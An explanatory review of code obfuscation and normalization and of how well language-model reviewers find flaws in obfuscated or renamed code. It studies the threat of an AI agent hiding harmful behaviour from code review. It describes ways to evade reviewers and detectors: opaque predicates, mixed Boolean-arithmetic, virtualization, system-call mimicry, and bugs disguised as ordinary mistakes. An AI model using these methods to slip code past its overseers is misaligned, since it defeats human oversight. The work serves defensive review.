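Renaming variables is not conservative in this sense, because the names are part of the recorded state. The paper handles renaming much as a normalizer does, by naming variables V1, V2 and so on in the order the program first assigns them. If the renaming meets one technical condition, the idealised detector is sound and complete for this change too.

The paper then examines a practical detector from earlier work that matches programs against templates of malicious behaviour. Assuming perfect oracles, this detector is complete for three changes: reordering the code without changing the order in which it runs, inserting instructions that have no effect, and renaming variables. It is not complete for replacing instructions with equivalent ones, because it matches an instruction to a template step only if both use the same operator.

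A normalizer's developers could state their guarantee in the same way, by listing the transformations whose variants it reduces to the same text. The list matters because attackers look for transformations it omits, as they did with the seven that Wang and colleagues' normalizer did not handle. The definitions also start from a known M. If an AI agent writes new harmful code, there is no known M to compare it with, so the guarantee does not apply.

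### Can a rewriting provably hide how a program works?

Cryptographers have studied how to obfuscate a program, which means rewriting it so that nobody can learn how it works from its text. Everyday obfuscation methods, which the next section covers, have no proof that they work. Jain and colleagues report that a 2021 contest for such methods received 97 entries and that participants broke every one before it ended. A method with a proof would be a more serious obstacle to any reviewer who relies on reading the code.

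*On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010) starts with the strongest goal for obfuscation, which is to turn a program into a "virtual black box". Anyone holding the text of such a program could efficiently work out only what they could also have worked out by choosing inputs and looking at the outputs. The paper proves that no obfuscator can achieve this for all programs, on the standard assumption that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

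The proof relies on the fact that someone who has a program's text can give it to another program as input. One program returns a secret reply when it receives a secret password, and returns 0 otherwise. A second program takes any program as input, tries the password on it, and reports whether it returns the secret reply. Someone with the text of both can run the second on the first and get "yes", however thoroughly an obfuscator has scrambled them. Someone who can only send inputs to the two programs has almost no chance of guessing the password, and so cannot tell the first from a program that always returns 0. Barak and colleagues combined the two into a single program whose source anyone can reconstruct from any equivalent version, although no one can learn anything useful about it from its inputs and outputs alone.

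This result is only modestly encouraging for a reviewer. It means no technique can make every program reveal nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. But the programs in the proof are, in the paper's words, "somewhat contrived", and the proof does not show that a reviewer could understand an ordinary program after obfuscation.

### Indistinguishability obfuscation

The same paper proposed a weaker goal that its proof does not rule out. An indistinguishability obfuscator O takes a circuit, which is a fixed network of logic gates with a fixed number of inputs, and returns another circuit that computes the same function. Take any two circuits C0 and C1 that compute the same function and have the same size k. No efficient algorithm A may be able to tell their obfuscated versions apart:

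|Pr[A(O(C0)) = 1] − Pr[A(O(C1)) = 1]| ≤ α(k)

The left side measures how differently A responds to the two versions. The bound α(k) is negligible, meaning it eventually falls below 1 divided by every fixed power of k.

With unlimited computing time, a canonical form would meet this definition perfectly. Barak and colleagues noted that O could return the alphabetically first circuit of the same size that computes the same function. O would then return the same circuit for C0 and C1, so the output could not reveal which one it was given. This does not contradict the earlier theorem, because a circuit has finitely many possible inputs and a computer can in principle try them all, although doing so would take far too long in practice.

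Jain and colleagues therefore call the output of an efficient obfuscator a "pseudocanonical form". The obfuscated versions of two equivalent circuits may differ, but no efficient algorithm can tell which version came from which circuit. They compare this to a pseudorandom number generator, whose output is not truly random but passes every efficient test of randomness.

For years nobody knew whether an efficient obfuscator of this kind was possible. Earlier proposals depended on mathematical assumptions invented for the purpose, and researchers disproved several of them. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2020) gave the first construction whose security follows from established assumptions. The construction relied on four assumptions, and a later version needs only three. Two of the original four concern the difficulty of solving linear equations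 with random errors added. The third concerns a kind of group used in public-key cryptography, and the fourth is that very simple pseudorandom generators exist.

Previous work had reduced the problem to one missing component, a pseudorandom generator. Part of its seed, or random input, had to be public, and computing its output had to require only simple arithmetic on the private part. Jain and colleagues built it from noisy equations in which most of the errors are zero, so a short list of corrections could handle the rest.

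The security proof holds only if its assumptions do, and a large quantum computer would break the scheme. Whether a quantum-safe version exists is the main open question in the field, according to Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025). The current candidates based on lattices, a different kind of mathematical problem, all rely on new assumptions, and researchers have already shown many of these to be false.

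Ordinary programs, unlike circuits, can accept inputs of any length, so their equivalence is again undecidable. *How to use Polynomially-Hard iO* (Dujmovic, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) gives a construction that handles such programs, but it guarantees indistinguishability only for pairs whose equivalence can be proved in a particular formal theory.

### Erasing signals while keeping the harm

An indistinguishability obfuscator would erase a message hidden in the choice between two circuits that have the same size and behave identically. Suppose an author sends circuit C0 to mean "no" and C1 to mean "yes", and a reviewer obfuscates whichever circuit arrives and passes on only the result. If the intended recipient could still recover the message noticeably better than by guessing, the recipient's method would distinguish the two obfuscated circuits, which the definition rules out. This holds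 whatever code the author and recipient had agreed on. No ordinary normalizer can do this in full, because it erases only signals in the features that its passes rewrite.

The guarantee applies only to signals that leave behaviour unchanged, and it holds under two conditions. The reviewer must pad circuits to a common size, since the definition does not cover circuits of different sizes, and the author must not control the obfuscator's random choices.

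Barak and colleagues used the same reasoning to show that indistinguishability obfuscation is incompatible with code watermarks that preserve behaviour. A watermarking scheme needs a detector that finds the mark in marked programs and rarely finds it in others. If the mark sometimes survived obfuscation, the detector would respond differently to the obfuscated marked program than to the original program padded to the same size and then obfuscated. But these two programs compute the same function, so no efficient detector can tell them apart. The conflict arises even if the mark only has to survive each removal attempt occasionally. It disappears if the mark changes the program's output on some input, and obfuscation might then even protect the mark by hiding where the change is. A later section covers practical watermarks, which face much weaker removal tools.

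Harmful behaviour survives obfuscation, as it survives normalization, because the resulting circuit computes the same function as the original. After obfuscation, however, a reviewer can no longer expect to understand the circuit by reading it. Barak and colleagues proved that an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator hides essentially as much as any other obfuscator could, if it first pads the circuit to the size of the other obfuscator's output. The definition of indistinguishability obfuscation does not directly guarantee that the result is unreadable, but if any method can make a program of that size unreadable, this one does too. A reviewer could read the code first and obfuscate it afterwards to remove signals, but nobody who received the result could check the reviewer's work by reading it.

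A detector can still run the program. Asghar and colleagues proved that no behaviour-preserving obfuscator can defeat every detector when the set of programs is known and a manageable number of test inputs separates the harmful programs from the harmless ones. The detector records how each program responds to those inputs, and even indistinguishability obfuscation does not change the responses. The condition is demanding, and it fails when a harmful action occurs only on a rare input that nobody thinks to test. The proof also covers only programs that the detector has already seen in their original form.

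### The present cost

Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025, revised June 2026) state in *Diamond iO* that indistinguishability obfuscation "remains far from practical". They estimate that their design makes one step, previously a major bottleneck, at least 2^118 times faster than an earlier method. Most of the remaining computation is in the underlying encryption scheme.

*The First Steps Toward Practical iO?*, a Zero Knowledge podcast newsletter about the same project, reports that obfuscating a 4-bit circuit can take more than six hours and produce a 50-gigabyte file. A function with four input bits has a truth table of 16 rows, which a reviewer could read in a few seconds.

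Even these figures came from incomplete software. Suegami's July 2025 slides, *Talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop*, explained that the program encrypted a fixed key instead of a whole circuit and left out a step needed for full obfuscation. Its security settings might also have been too optimistic. The project's 2026 roadmap, PSE's *Machina iO*, set a target of 64 input bits for the third quarter and described it as the first practical obfuscation beyond the scale of a lookup table. Comparing two 32-bit numbers, which takes part of one line in ordinary code, uses 64 input bits.

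## How control flow, arithmetic and builtin calls can obscure behaviour

Cryptographic obfuscation is too slow for real programs, so anyone hiding behaviour today has to rely on ordinary obfuscation. Normalization undoes the simplest methods, such as misleading names and odd layout, but it preserves control flow, arithmetic and builtin calls, which can still make behaviour hard to read.

Most research on obfuscation studies honest developers who obfuscate programs to protect trade secrets from rivals, whereas in a code review the developer may be the malicious party and the reader is the one defending against harm. De Sutter (2025), in *A New Framework of Software Obfuscation Evaluation Criteria*, notes that a rival with full access to the program can always succeed given enough time, so practical obfuscation aims only to make the effort unprofitable. A reviewer may have less time than a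 determined rival but can reject code that is too hard to follow.

### Control flow

In *A Taxonomy of Obfuscating Transformations*, Collberg, Thomborson and Low (1997) sorted obfuscation methods by what they change. Layout transformations change formatting and names, data transformations change how a program stores its values, and control transformations change its control flow. Some control transformations split related code or merge unrelated code, for example by copying a function's body into every place that calls it. Others reorder independent statements, add code that has no effect, or replace a simple condition with a complicated one.

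A normalizer is a mild obfuscator under this classification, because it discards formatting and scrambles names. Collberg and colleagues expected the loss of names to confuse a reader much more than the loss of formatting, because names carry a lot of information.

Their definition of an obfuscating transformation is looser than the definition of a semantics-preserving one. The new program must give the same output whenever the original finishes normally, but it may also create files or send messages, as long as the user does not notice. A code reviewer would count these additions as changes in behaviour.

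The three authors first proposed potency, resilience and cost as measures of a transformation's quality. They added stealth in 1998, and *Breaking Abstractions and Unstructuring Data Structures*, by Collberg, Thomborson and Low, defines all four:

- Potency is how much harder the transformation makes the program for a person to understand.
- Resilience is how well the transformation withstands an automatic deobfuscator, which is a tool that tries to undo it.
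- Stealth is how well the new code blends in with the rest of the program.
- Cost is the extra time and memory that the program needs afterwards.

The potency of a transformation is E(P′)/E(P) − 1, where E is a complexity score, P is the original program and P′ is the transformed program. Suppose the score counts the conditions that control loops and branches. The normalized averaging function from the first section has two, one for its loop and one for its comparison. Adding another condition raises the score to three, so the potency is 3/2 − 1, or 0.5.

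Code can easily raise this score without confusing anyone. The line `if 5 == 2:` adds a condition, but any tool can detect that it is false. Resilience is meant to account for this. It depends on how long a programmer needs to build a deobfuscator and how much time and memory the deobfuscator uses. The scale runs from trivial to one-way, where one-way changes permanently remove information, such as the original names.

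De Sutter criticises both measures. Complexity scores come from work on ordinary software and take little account of what the reader already knows. One-way resilience has also weakened, because machine learning can now suggest useful names even when it cannot recover the originals.

Many control transformations depend on an opaque predicate, a condition whose outcome the obfuscator knows but a deobfuscator cannot easily work out. This harmless example uses a condition from the 1998 paper, with `v0` and `v1` as whole numbers:

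```python
if 7 * v1 * v1 - 1 != v0 * v0:
    v2 += 1
```

The condition is always true, so the addition always runs. The right side is a square number, so dividing it by 4 leaves a remainder of 0 or 1. The left side leaves 2 or 3, so the two sides are never equal. A normalizer that removes only obviously constant conditions would keep this one, and a reader might think the program sometimes skips the addition.

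Collberg and colleagues call an opaque predicate trivial if a tool can resolve it within one stretch of code without branches, and weak if the tool needs the control-flow graph of a whole function. Conditions that depend on simple library functions are also trivial. For instance, a tool with a table of library facts can determine that a random number between 1 and 5 is never negative. The example above requires some number theory, but a tool programmed to try remainders could resolve it by checking 16 cases.

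### What malware normalizers recovered

Malware research provides some of the best measurements of how much obfuscation a tool can undo. *Malware normalization* (Christodorescu, Kinder and colleagues, 2005) introduced a normalizer for compiled programs, and *Software Transformations to Improve Malware Detection* (Christodorescu, Jha and colleagues) tested a normalizer with four commercial virus scanners. The scanners searched files for byte sequences from known viruses, so they could miss a copy whose code had been rearranged.

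The normalizer handles three kinds of obfuscation. Code reordering scatters a program's instructions and connects them with jumps. The normalizer follows the control-flow graph, removes the needless jumps and puts the instructions back in execution order. Junk insertion adds instructions that have no overall effect. The normalizer finds them by testing whether stretches of code with one entry and one exit leave every value unchanged. Packing stores the program in compressed or encrypted form, with a routine that unpacks it at run time. The normalizer runs a packed program in an emulator until the program starts to execute code it has written to memory, then saves the result.

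Removing junk instructions does not always recover the original code. Suppose a virus adds 1 to a number, and an obfuscated copy adds 1, subtracts 1, adds 2 and subtracts 1. Removing the first two steps leaves "add 2, subtract 1", while removing the last three leaves "add 1". Both results are correct. The normalizer always makes the same choice so that all variants should end up in one form. The scanner has to take its byte sequence from that form.

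The researchers made 712 reordered variants of ten viruses. Before normalization, scanners detected between 10% and 82% of the variants, depending on the scanner and how much code the researchers had reordered. After normalization, the scanners detected all of them. For 570 variants containing junk code, normalization raised detection from between 7.5% and 90% to 100%. It also improved detection of 90 variants made with seven packing tools, but not to 100%, partly because some scanners also relied on the position of the program's first instruction, which unpacking could change.

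The perfect score is impressive, but the variants came from known viruses and used only changes that the normalizer covered, so it is little evidence that the normalizer would help detect new harmful code. Its test for junk could miss stretches containing loops, and it did not yet handle opaque predicates. *Evolution and Detection of Polymorphic and Metamorphic Malwares* (Sharma and Sahay, 2014) reports a detection rate of up to 81% for a later normalizer that can store many obfuscation methods.

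Java and Python source code is easier to review than compiled Java in one respect, because its author has fewer ways to obscure the control flow. Reordering relies on jumps to arbitrary places, which Java bytecode allows but the two source languages do not.

Once a tool has copied a function's body into its callers and deleted the function, the code no longer shows that those lines belonged together. The steps are all still there, but the reader has to work out what they do as a group. Table interpretation is harder to read. It turns part of a program into a table of made-up instructions and adds a small interpreter to run them. The control-flow graph then shows only the interpreter's loop, and the behaviour is in the table, which looks like data. Collberg and colleagues rated its potency very high but its resilience rather low, because a deobfuscator can replace each table entry with the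 code that the interpreter would run. Table interpretation also makes the affected code ten to a hundred times slower.

### Arithmetic

Computers can combine numbers with ordinary arithmetic or with operations on their individual binary digits. An expression that mixes the two is called mixed Boolean-arithmetic, or MBA. Bathie, Mouillon and Fijalkow (2026), in *GPU-Accelerated Synthesis of Mixed-Boolean Arithmetic*, give a standard example:

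x + y = (x xor y) + 2(x and y)

The operation xor gives 1 in each binary place where exactly one of the numbers has a 1. This is the sum without any carrying. The operation and gives 1 where both numbers have a 1, which are the places that produce a carry. A carry moves one place to the left, so it counts double. With 5 and 3:

```text
5          101
3          011
5 xor 3    110  = 6
5 and 3    001  = 1
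6 + 2 × 1       = 8
```

In Python, the right side is `(v0 ^ v1) + 2 * (v0 & v1)`. None of the normalizer passes described in the first section would turn it back into `v0 + v1`, but specialised simplifiers do this well.

The easiest expressions to simplify are linear MBAs, which are sums of bitwise expressions, each multiplied by a constant. Reichenwallner and Meerwald-Stadler (2023), in *Simplification of General Mixed Boolean-Arithmetic Expressions*, restate a theorem about them. For numbers of a fixed bit length, two linear MBAs are equal for all inputs exactly when they are equal for every combination of zeros and ones. The identity above has two variables, so four cases are enough:

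| x | y | x + y | (x xor y) + 2(x and y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 + 2 = 2 |

Checking these four rows is enough to prove the identity for every pair of 32-bit numbers, whereas a full truth table would have 2^64 rows. Linear MBAs are therefore another limited class of expressions with a practical canonical form, at least when they have few variables.

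The shortcut fails for other MBAs. For example, x² equals x when x is 0 or 1, but not when x is 2. Reichenwallner and Meerwald-Stadler's tool, GAMBA, simplifies the linear parts of such expressions, replaces difficult parts with new variables, simplifies again, and puts the difficult parts back.

The tool GAMBA simplified all 15,500 expressions in four public collections. Older tools had succeeded on between 8.6% and 85.6% of the largest one. A fifth collection, the hardest, had 500 expressions with an average of 282 operators, variables and constants each. GAMBA simplified 98.4% of them, in about an eighth of a second on average. For the other eight, it produced a much shorter expression but could not confirm that it was equivalent to the original.

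Expressions with many variables, or with constants inside the bitwise operations, remain difficult to simplify. GAMBA can simplify some expressions with such constants, but *Deobfuscation of Semi-Linear Mixed Boolean-Arithmetic Expressions* (2024) describes existing simplifiers as ineffective on this type and proposes an extension to handle it.

Another approach, from Bathie and colleagues, ignores how an expression is written. Their program evaluates it on 16 random inputs, then searches for the shortest formula that gives the same outputs, testing huge numbers of candidates in parallel on a graphics processor. With a limit of 60 seconds, it found nearly all formulas with up to 11 operators and variables, some with 12 to 16, and none larger. These sizes refer to the simplest known formula, so the program can easily recover a plain sum however long its disguised version is, but not a computation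 that is complicated even in its simplest form. Matching outputs on 16 random inputs also doesn't prove that the formula is equivalent to the original expression, since the two could differ on some rare input.

A normalizer could use such a simplifier, but it would need to know the variables' types. In Python, `v0 + v1` also works on fractions, while `^` and `&` raise an error. Replacing one form with the other is safe only if both values are certain to be integers.

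### Builtin calls

A reader who cannot follow a program's arithmetic can often still see which functions it calls. Collberg and colleagues noted that Java programs refer to standard library classes by names that an obfuscator cannot change, and that calls to these classes give useful clues to anyone studying the program. Malware researchers often study system calls, the requests a running program makes to the operating system, such as to open a file or send data.

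In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (1996), Forrest and colleagues recorded the short sequences of system calls that programs made in normal use. They treated unfamiliar sequences as a sign of a possible attack. Later detectors of this type learn from both malware and harmless programs. They record every sequence of n consecutive calls, known as an n-gram.

Suppose a program copies a file with the calls open, read, write and close. A sliding window of three calls gives two sequences, open-read-write and read-write-close. If the program also calls time between read and write, the sequences become open-read-time, read-time-write and time-write-close. Neither original sequence remains, but the program still makes the same copy.

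In *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (2002), Wagner and Soto showed that an attacker can carry out an attack using only sequences of system calls that a detector accepts as normal. A familiar sequence is therefore weak evidence that a program is harmless.

*FEEBO* (Banescu, Wüchner and colleagues, 2015) measured how much changes to a program's sequence of system calls affect malware classifiers. Its tool intercepts a running program's system calls and can insert extra calls or delay existing ones, while trying to keep the program working as before. The study ran 100 malware samples under 375 combinations of settings. The classifiers were trained on the unaltered calls of the same samples and of 100 harmless programs, so without any changes they should have recognised all the malware.

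Detection fell roughly quadratically as the altered sequences diverged from the originals. Inserted calls lowered it more than delays did. Longer windows were more sensitive to these changes than short ones, since a single extra call disrupts every window that spans it. Classifiers that counted the calls in each window but ignored their order did no better. The study did not measure false positive rates, because the researchers left the harmless programs unchanged.

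These classifiers received only the names of the calls. A person or model reading source code can also see each call's arguments and where they come from. In the copying example, the reader can check that the program writes the same data it read, whatever calls come in between.

Calls are still the best starting point for a structure-only reviewer because a program cannot affect the outside world without them. To delete a file or open a network connection, a program must go through the operating system, using a builtin call, an imported library or some other interface. Banescu and colleagues distinguish system calls, which can affect the rest of the computer, from internal computations, which involve only the program's own memory. Collberg and colleagues suggested that an obfuscator could replace a library's dictionary class with its own version, which works because a dictionary only organises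 values in memory.

A reviewer who sees the name `unlink` in the file-deleting routine from the second section knows to check which files it deletes, however confusing the surrounding code is. The normalized averaging function calls only `max` and `round`, so it cannot access a file if its inputs are ordinary lists and numbers.

This reasoning depends on knowing what each call refers to. The name `unlink` identifies the library function only if the object before the dot comes from that library. Some languages also let a program compute a function's name at runtime and use it to select the function. A reviewer who cannot tell what a call does should treat it as capable of anything, and can ask the author to replace it with a direct call.

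A list of calls does not help when the harm lies in a wrong result. Suppose the averaging function tests `v4 >= v1` instead of `v4 > v1`, so it includes readings equal to the floor. For the readings 5, 10 and 8 and a floor of 5, it returns 7.67 instead of 9.0, but the calls to `max` and `round` are the same in both versions. The error could be dangerous if another system uses the average to decide when to sound an alarm. The reviewer can find it only by knowing what the function is supposed to calculate.

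### Deobfuscation with language models

Normalizers and simplifiers undo only the kinds of change their developers planned for. Language models might be more flexible, and several studies from 2025 and 2026 have tested them as deobfuscators.

In early tests, models handled rewritten arithmetic poorly. *Deconstructing Obfuscation* (2025) gave models assembly code, a readable form of machine instructions, in which an obfuscator had replaced simple operations with equivalent ones. All five models that completed this test made errors reconstructing the arithmetic. GPT-4.5 added constants that were not in the original code. In *Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026), a model correctly predicted the output of programs with rewritten arithmetic about 67% of the time, and the study's method of directing the model's attention to the relevant code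 did not help.

*Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026) made more than two million obfuscated versions of 2,092 C and C++ programs. Models tried to restore clear code from pseudocode, an approximate reconstruction of the source code from the compiled program. Reasoning ability and specialised training mattered more than model size. Under severe obfuscation, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 62.89% for preserving the program's meaning. A model trained specifically for deobfuscation scored 58.30%, and one trained more broadly on compiled code scored 54.62%. The score combines comparisons of learned representations and of symbolic features, so it is not the percentage of restored programs that worked correctly.

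On obfuscated malware, the reasoning models reduced code complexity by nearly 60%. Simplified code is useful to a reviewer only if it still does the same thing, and the models with task-specific training were best at preserving its behaviour. The study's models, which also included GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1, are far behind those available in late 2026, so the scores probably understate what current models can do.

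A model may not need a separate deobfuscation step. In *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code*, Wen, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to translate short programs from four languages into Python and ran tests on the results. GPT-4.1's translations passed 92.9% of the time with the original code and 90.0% with obfuscated code. When it first tried to restore the obfuscated code and then translated the restoration, the rate fell to 86.8%. The extra step lowered the success rate for six of the seven models.

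The step corrected 69.8% of the cases where GPT-4.1 had translated the original code correctly but failed on the obfuscated version. However, it also caused failures in 8.4% of the much larger group of programs that the model could already translate in obfuscated form. The obfuscation in this study mostly consisted of renaming, removing comments and symbols, and adding unreachable code, so the results may not hold for more heavily restructured programs.

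For a code reviewer, a faulty restoration is worse than a failed one. If a model misclassifies an important branch as clutter, it may omit that branch, and the reviewer would then approve code that behaves differently from the program that will run. A restored version can help the reviewer understand the code, but each conclusion still has to be checked against the original. An algebraic simplifier is safer in this respect because it can often prove that its output is equivalent to its input.

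### Concealment and stealth

Code that hides its behaviour well often looks strange. Collberg and colleagues introduced stealth as a measure because a reader can easily spot new code that differs greatly from the rest of the program. What counts as strange depends on the program. The expression `(v0 ^ v1) + 2 * (v0 & v1)` would stand out in one that prepares invoices, but similar expressions are common in code for encryption or compression.

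Researchers have trained classifiers to recognise obfuscation by the patterns it leaves. *Fine-Grained Static Detection of Obfuscation Transforms Using Ensemble-Learning and Semantic Reasoning* (Tofighi-Shirazi, Asăvoae and Elbaz-Vincent, 2019) describes an earlier classifier by Salem and colleagues that was up to 100% accurate in an ordinary test, but at most 61% accurate when the test programs performed different tasks from the training programs. The classifier had evidently learned to recognise the tasks as well as the obfuscation.

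Tofighi-Shirazi and colleagues tried to avoid this by analysing what the code computes instead of its exact instructions. They used symbolic execution, which follows a program with symbols in place of actual inputs and records a formula for each value. Their classifiers identified the type of obfuscation with up to 91% accuracy and could recognise several types in the same program.

The training samples came from two publicly available obfuscators, each of which leaves characteristic patterns. An AI agent that writes confusing code directly might not leave the same patterns, so the accuracy could be lower on its code. Obfuscation also doesn't prove harm, because companies use it to protect their products and sometimes make it conspicuous on purpose to discourage copying.

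Companies and AI agents have little reason to obfuscate source code that they submit for review. A simplifier can therefore help reviewers detect suspicious code as well as read it. If the simplifier reduces a long expression to `v0 + v1`, the reviewer learns what the expression does and can ask why the author did not write the sum directly.

Heavier disguises tend to be easier to notice, which is a problem for an author who wants to hide something. But harm that looks like an ordinary mistake needs no disguise. Changing `>` to `>=` in the averaging function adds no conditions or running time, and it leaves nothing for a deobfuscator to undo or for a detector of unusual code to flag. A test with a reading exactly equal to the floor would expose the change if the specification defines whether such a reading should count.

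## How well language models review restructured or nameless code

A change from `>` to `>=` looks ordinary, so catching it depends on how well the reviewer understands the program. In a structure-only review, a language model doesn't see the programmer's names, and the author may also have arranged the code unusually. Researchers have tested these difficulties separately, by changing only the names in programs or by changing the structure.

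### Reading code without names

Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, tested how much models rely on names by asking for summaries of Python programs before and after renaming. Some of the programs were ordinary classes from a collection called ClassEval, and others were solutions to programming-contest problems. GPT-4o graded the summaries, and the researchers converted the grades to a scale of 0 to 100:

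| Model | Classes, original names | Classes, renamed | Contest code, original names | Contest code, renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.3 | 58.7 | 73.4 | 70.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 87.2 | 72.1 | 87.7 | 82.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 87.7 | 76.7 | 83.6 | 78.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.2 | 66.4 | 77.5 | 78.2 |

One of the classes implemented the game Minesweeper. GPT-4o recognised the game from the original code, but after renaming it only described updates to a grid, line by line. Contest code lost much less because it has little to lose. Its variable names had a median length of about two characters, compared with eight in the classes, and the algorithm itself usually shows what the program is for. (GPT-4o graded its own summaries too, so the scores are better evidence of how much each model lost than of which model is best.)

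Most software submitted for review probably resembles the classes more than the contest code. After normalization, a model can still describe each step but may not recognise what the steps are for. A written specification would supply some of the missing information, but the models in this experiment had only the code.

Renaming can lower a model's accuracy at predicting what a program returns, even though it doesn't change the result. Le and colleagues tested this on 37 classes and 96 contest solutions with complicated control flow. They tried several kinds of new name, including neutral placeholders such as `var1`, which resemble a normalizer's output. On the classes, these placeholders lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 76.6% to 70.2%, Qwen3-Coder's from 92.6% to 86.4% and DeepSeek V3's from 90.0% to 85.5%, while Llama 4 Maverick's rose from 81.1% to 83.4%. Names made of similar-looking characters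 lowered accuracy more in some cases, with DeepSeek V3's falling to 69.3%. A normalizer should therefore use placeholders that are easy to tell apart.

Some of the lost accuracy had probably come from memory rather than understanding. The researchers gave the programs new inputs and counted how often a model answered with the output from the original dataset. Llama 4 Maverick did this nine times on the contest programs with their original names, five times with similar-looking names and three times with misleading ones. The original names had apparently helped it recall answers from its training data.

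How much names matter compared with structure also depends on the programs in the test. In *Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding*, the small open model Qwen2.5-7B read Java programs and judged whether statements about their results were true. On one set of programs, its score fell from 76.49% to 40.20% after renaming, but only to 73.28% after control-flow flattening, which hides the order of a program's steps behind one central loop. On the other set, flattening lowered the score more, from 83.11% to 67.84%, while renaming lowered it to 74.51%.

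A score of 40.20% is also worse than guessing, which would get about half of the true-or-false questions right. The model must often have given wrong or unusable answers for reasons other than a lack of information. When the researchers directed its attention to the statements that determine the result, its score on the renamed programs rose to 78.30%, slightly above its score on the originals, so the code still contained what the model needed. A tool that traces data flow and points out the relevant lines might similarly help a structure-only reviewer.

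Removing meaningful names can even lead a model to analyze code more closely. In a sample of questions that Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly in every version, 98.0% of its explanations for the renamed programs referred to statements in the code, compared with 86.5% for the originals. The model was also less likely to answer without giving any reasoning for the renamed programs.

All of these tests measure understanding, but a reviewer has to find problems. *Impact of identifier normalization on vulnerability detection techniques* (2025) compared three kinds of detector on known flaws in C and C++ projects. LineVul, a specialised machine-learning model, had an F1 score of about 0.9 with the original names but did significantly worse after normalization, evidently because it had learned to rely on the names. Llama3, a general language model, performed poorly at first, but after further training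 on the task it gave consistent results with and without the original names. Two conventional scanners, Flawfinder and CppCheck, had F1 scores of about 0.1 either way.

The Llama3 result agrees with that of Gonçalves, who measured a loss of only two points after adding a normalizer to a retrained LLaMA model. A language model can evidently learn to find flaws in code without names, at least when the flaws resemble those in its training data.

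### Finding flaws after restructuring

*A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested changes to both names and structure. It used 565 files, each with a known flaw, in C, C++, Python and Solidity, a language for blockchain programs. GPT-4o rewrote the files using 19 techniques, some applied in groups, to produce 12 kinds of altered version. Fifteen models from the Qwen, Llama, DeepSeek and OpenAI families, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, then looked for flaws in the originals and the rewrites.

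The researchers scored each answer from 1 to 4 and then counted successes in two ways:

| Score | What the model reported | Detailed scoring | Yes-or-no scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No flaws | Failure | Failure |
| 2 | Only flaws other than the known one | Failure | Success |
| 3 | Only the known flaw | Success | Success |
| 4 | The known flaw and others | Success | Success |

Yes-or-no scoring counts it as a success when a model reports any flaw in a flawed file, even if it misses the known one. For example, a model succeeds if it reports only a weak password rule when the known flaw is a missing length check. Success rates were about 40% higher on average under this scoring, and the rewrites rarely lowered them. Qwen2.5-14B's success rate on the C files even rose from 39% to 80% after renaming.

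Because every file contained a flaw, a model that flagged every file would have scored 100%. Renaming may just have made Qwen2.5-14B more likely to flag any file. Checking whether it also got better at telling flawed code from harmless code would have required harmless files. Detailed scoring is stricter but doesn't penalise false alarms either, since a model that lists ten flaws succeeds if one is correct.

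Under detailed scoring, the total number of successes changed little, because the rewrites hid some flaws but exposed others. The table below shows each outcome as a share of all comparisons between an original file and an altered version.

| Language | Found before, missed after | Missed before, found after |
|---|---|---|
| Solidity | 10.7% | 8.1% |
| C++ | 9.2% | 6.4% |
| C | 8.4% | 7.1% |
| Python | 7.5% | 6.7% |

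The two columns differ by less than three points in every language, but the verdict changed in 14% to 19% of comparisons. A model that misses a flaw in one version of a program might well find it in another, so reviewing code both before and after normalization could catch more flaws than reviewing only one version. It would probably also produce more false alarms.

The average change was small, but the heaviest restructuring had a large effect. Virtualization, the same idea as the table interpretation described in the previous section, was up to about 80% effective at defeating detection in the C and C++ files. DeepSeek-R1 found the known flaw in 29% of the original C files but only 5% of the virtualized ones. Mixing programming languages within a program came second, at about 75%. Both are easy to notice, however.

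A normalizer also makes two of the milder changes in the study, replacing names with meaningless ones and deleting comments. DeepSeek-V3 found the known flaw in 83% of the Solidity files when the code kept its original names and in 77% when the names were meaningless. For C, the rate fell from 17% to 15%, and for Python it rose from 24% to 28%. Deleting the comments raised the rate to 88% for Solidity, 22% for C and 29% for Python. These differences are small, and GPT-4o may have made mistakes when it rewrote the files. Still, they suggest that a normalizer can remove comments without making flaws harder to find.

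The rewrites hurt models with fewer than 8 billion parameters the most, but above that size, making a model larger helped little. Models trained to reason step by step generally found more flaws in the original code, but in the Qwen and Llama families they were more likely than their ordinary counterparts to switch from a correct answer to a wrong one after a rewrite.

Li and colleagues also tested two coding agents, GitHub Copilot running GPT-5 and Codex running GPT-5-Codex, on 40 of the files. The agents generally found more flaws than the 15 models did, before and after the rewrites, but still struggled with virtualization and passages in assembly language. The paper is inconsistent about how robust the agents were, describing their losses as very low in one place and as almost identical to those of ordinary models in another. Neither description is strong evidence about typical code,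 because the researchers picked the files with the largest changes in the main experiment.

A smaller study, *Digital Camouflage* (Böke and Torka, 2025), did include harmless code. It gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 a set of 40 C functions, half vulnerable and half secure, which an obfuscator had restructured during compilation. The models often misclassified the restructured functions. Their precision, the share of alarms that are right, fell along with the share of vulnerable functions they caught. Greater suspicion alone therefore cannot explain the change, although 40 functions is a small sample.

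### Ordinary changes to large programs

The rewrites in these studies often look artificial. Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis*, studied changes that developers make in their normal work. They had noticed that an agent's success could differ sharply between neighbouring versions of the same project, even when both did the same thing and contained the same flaw.

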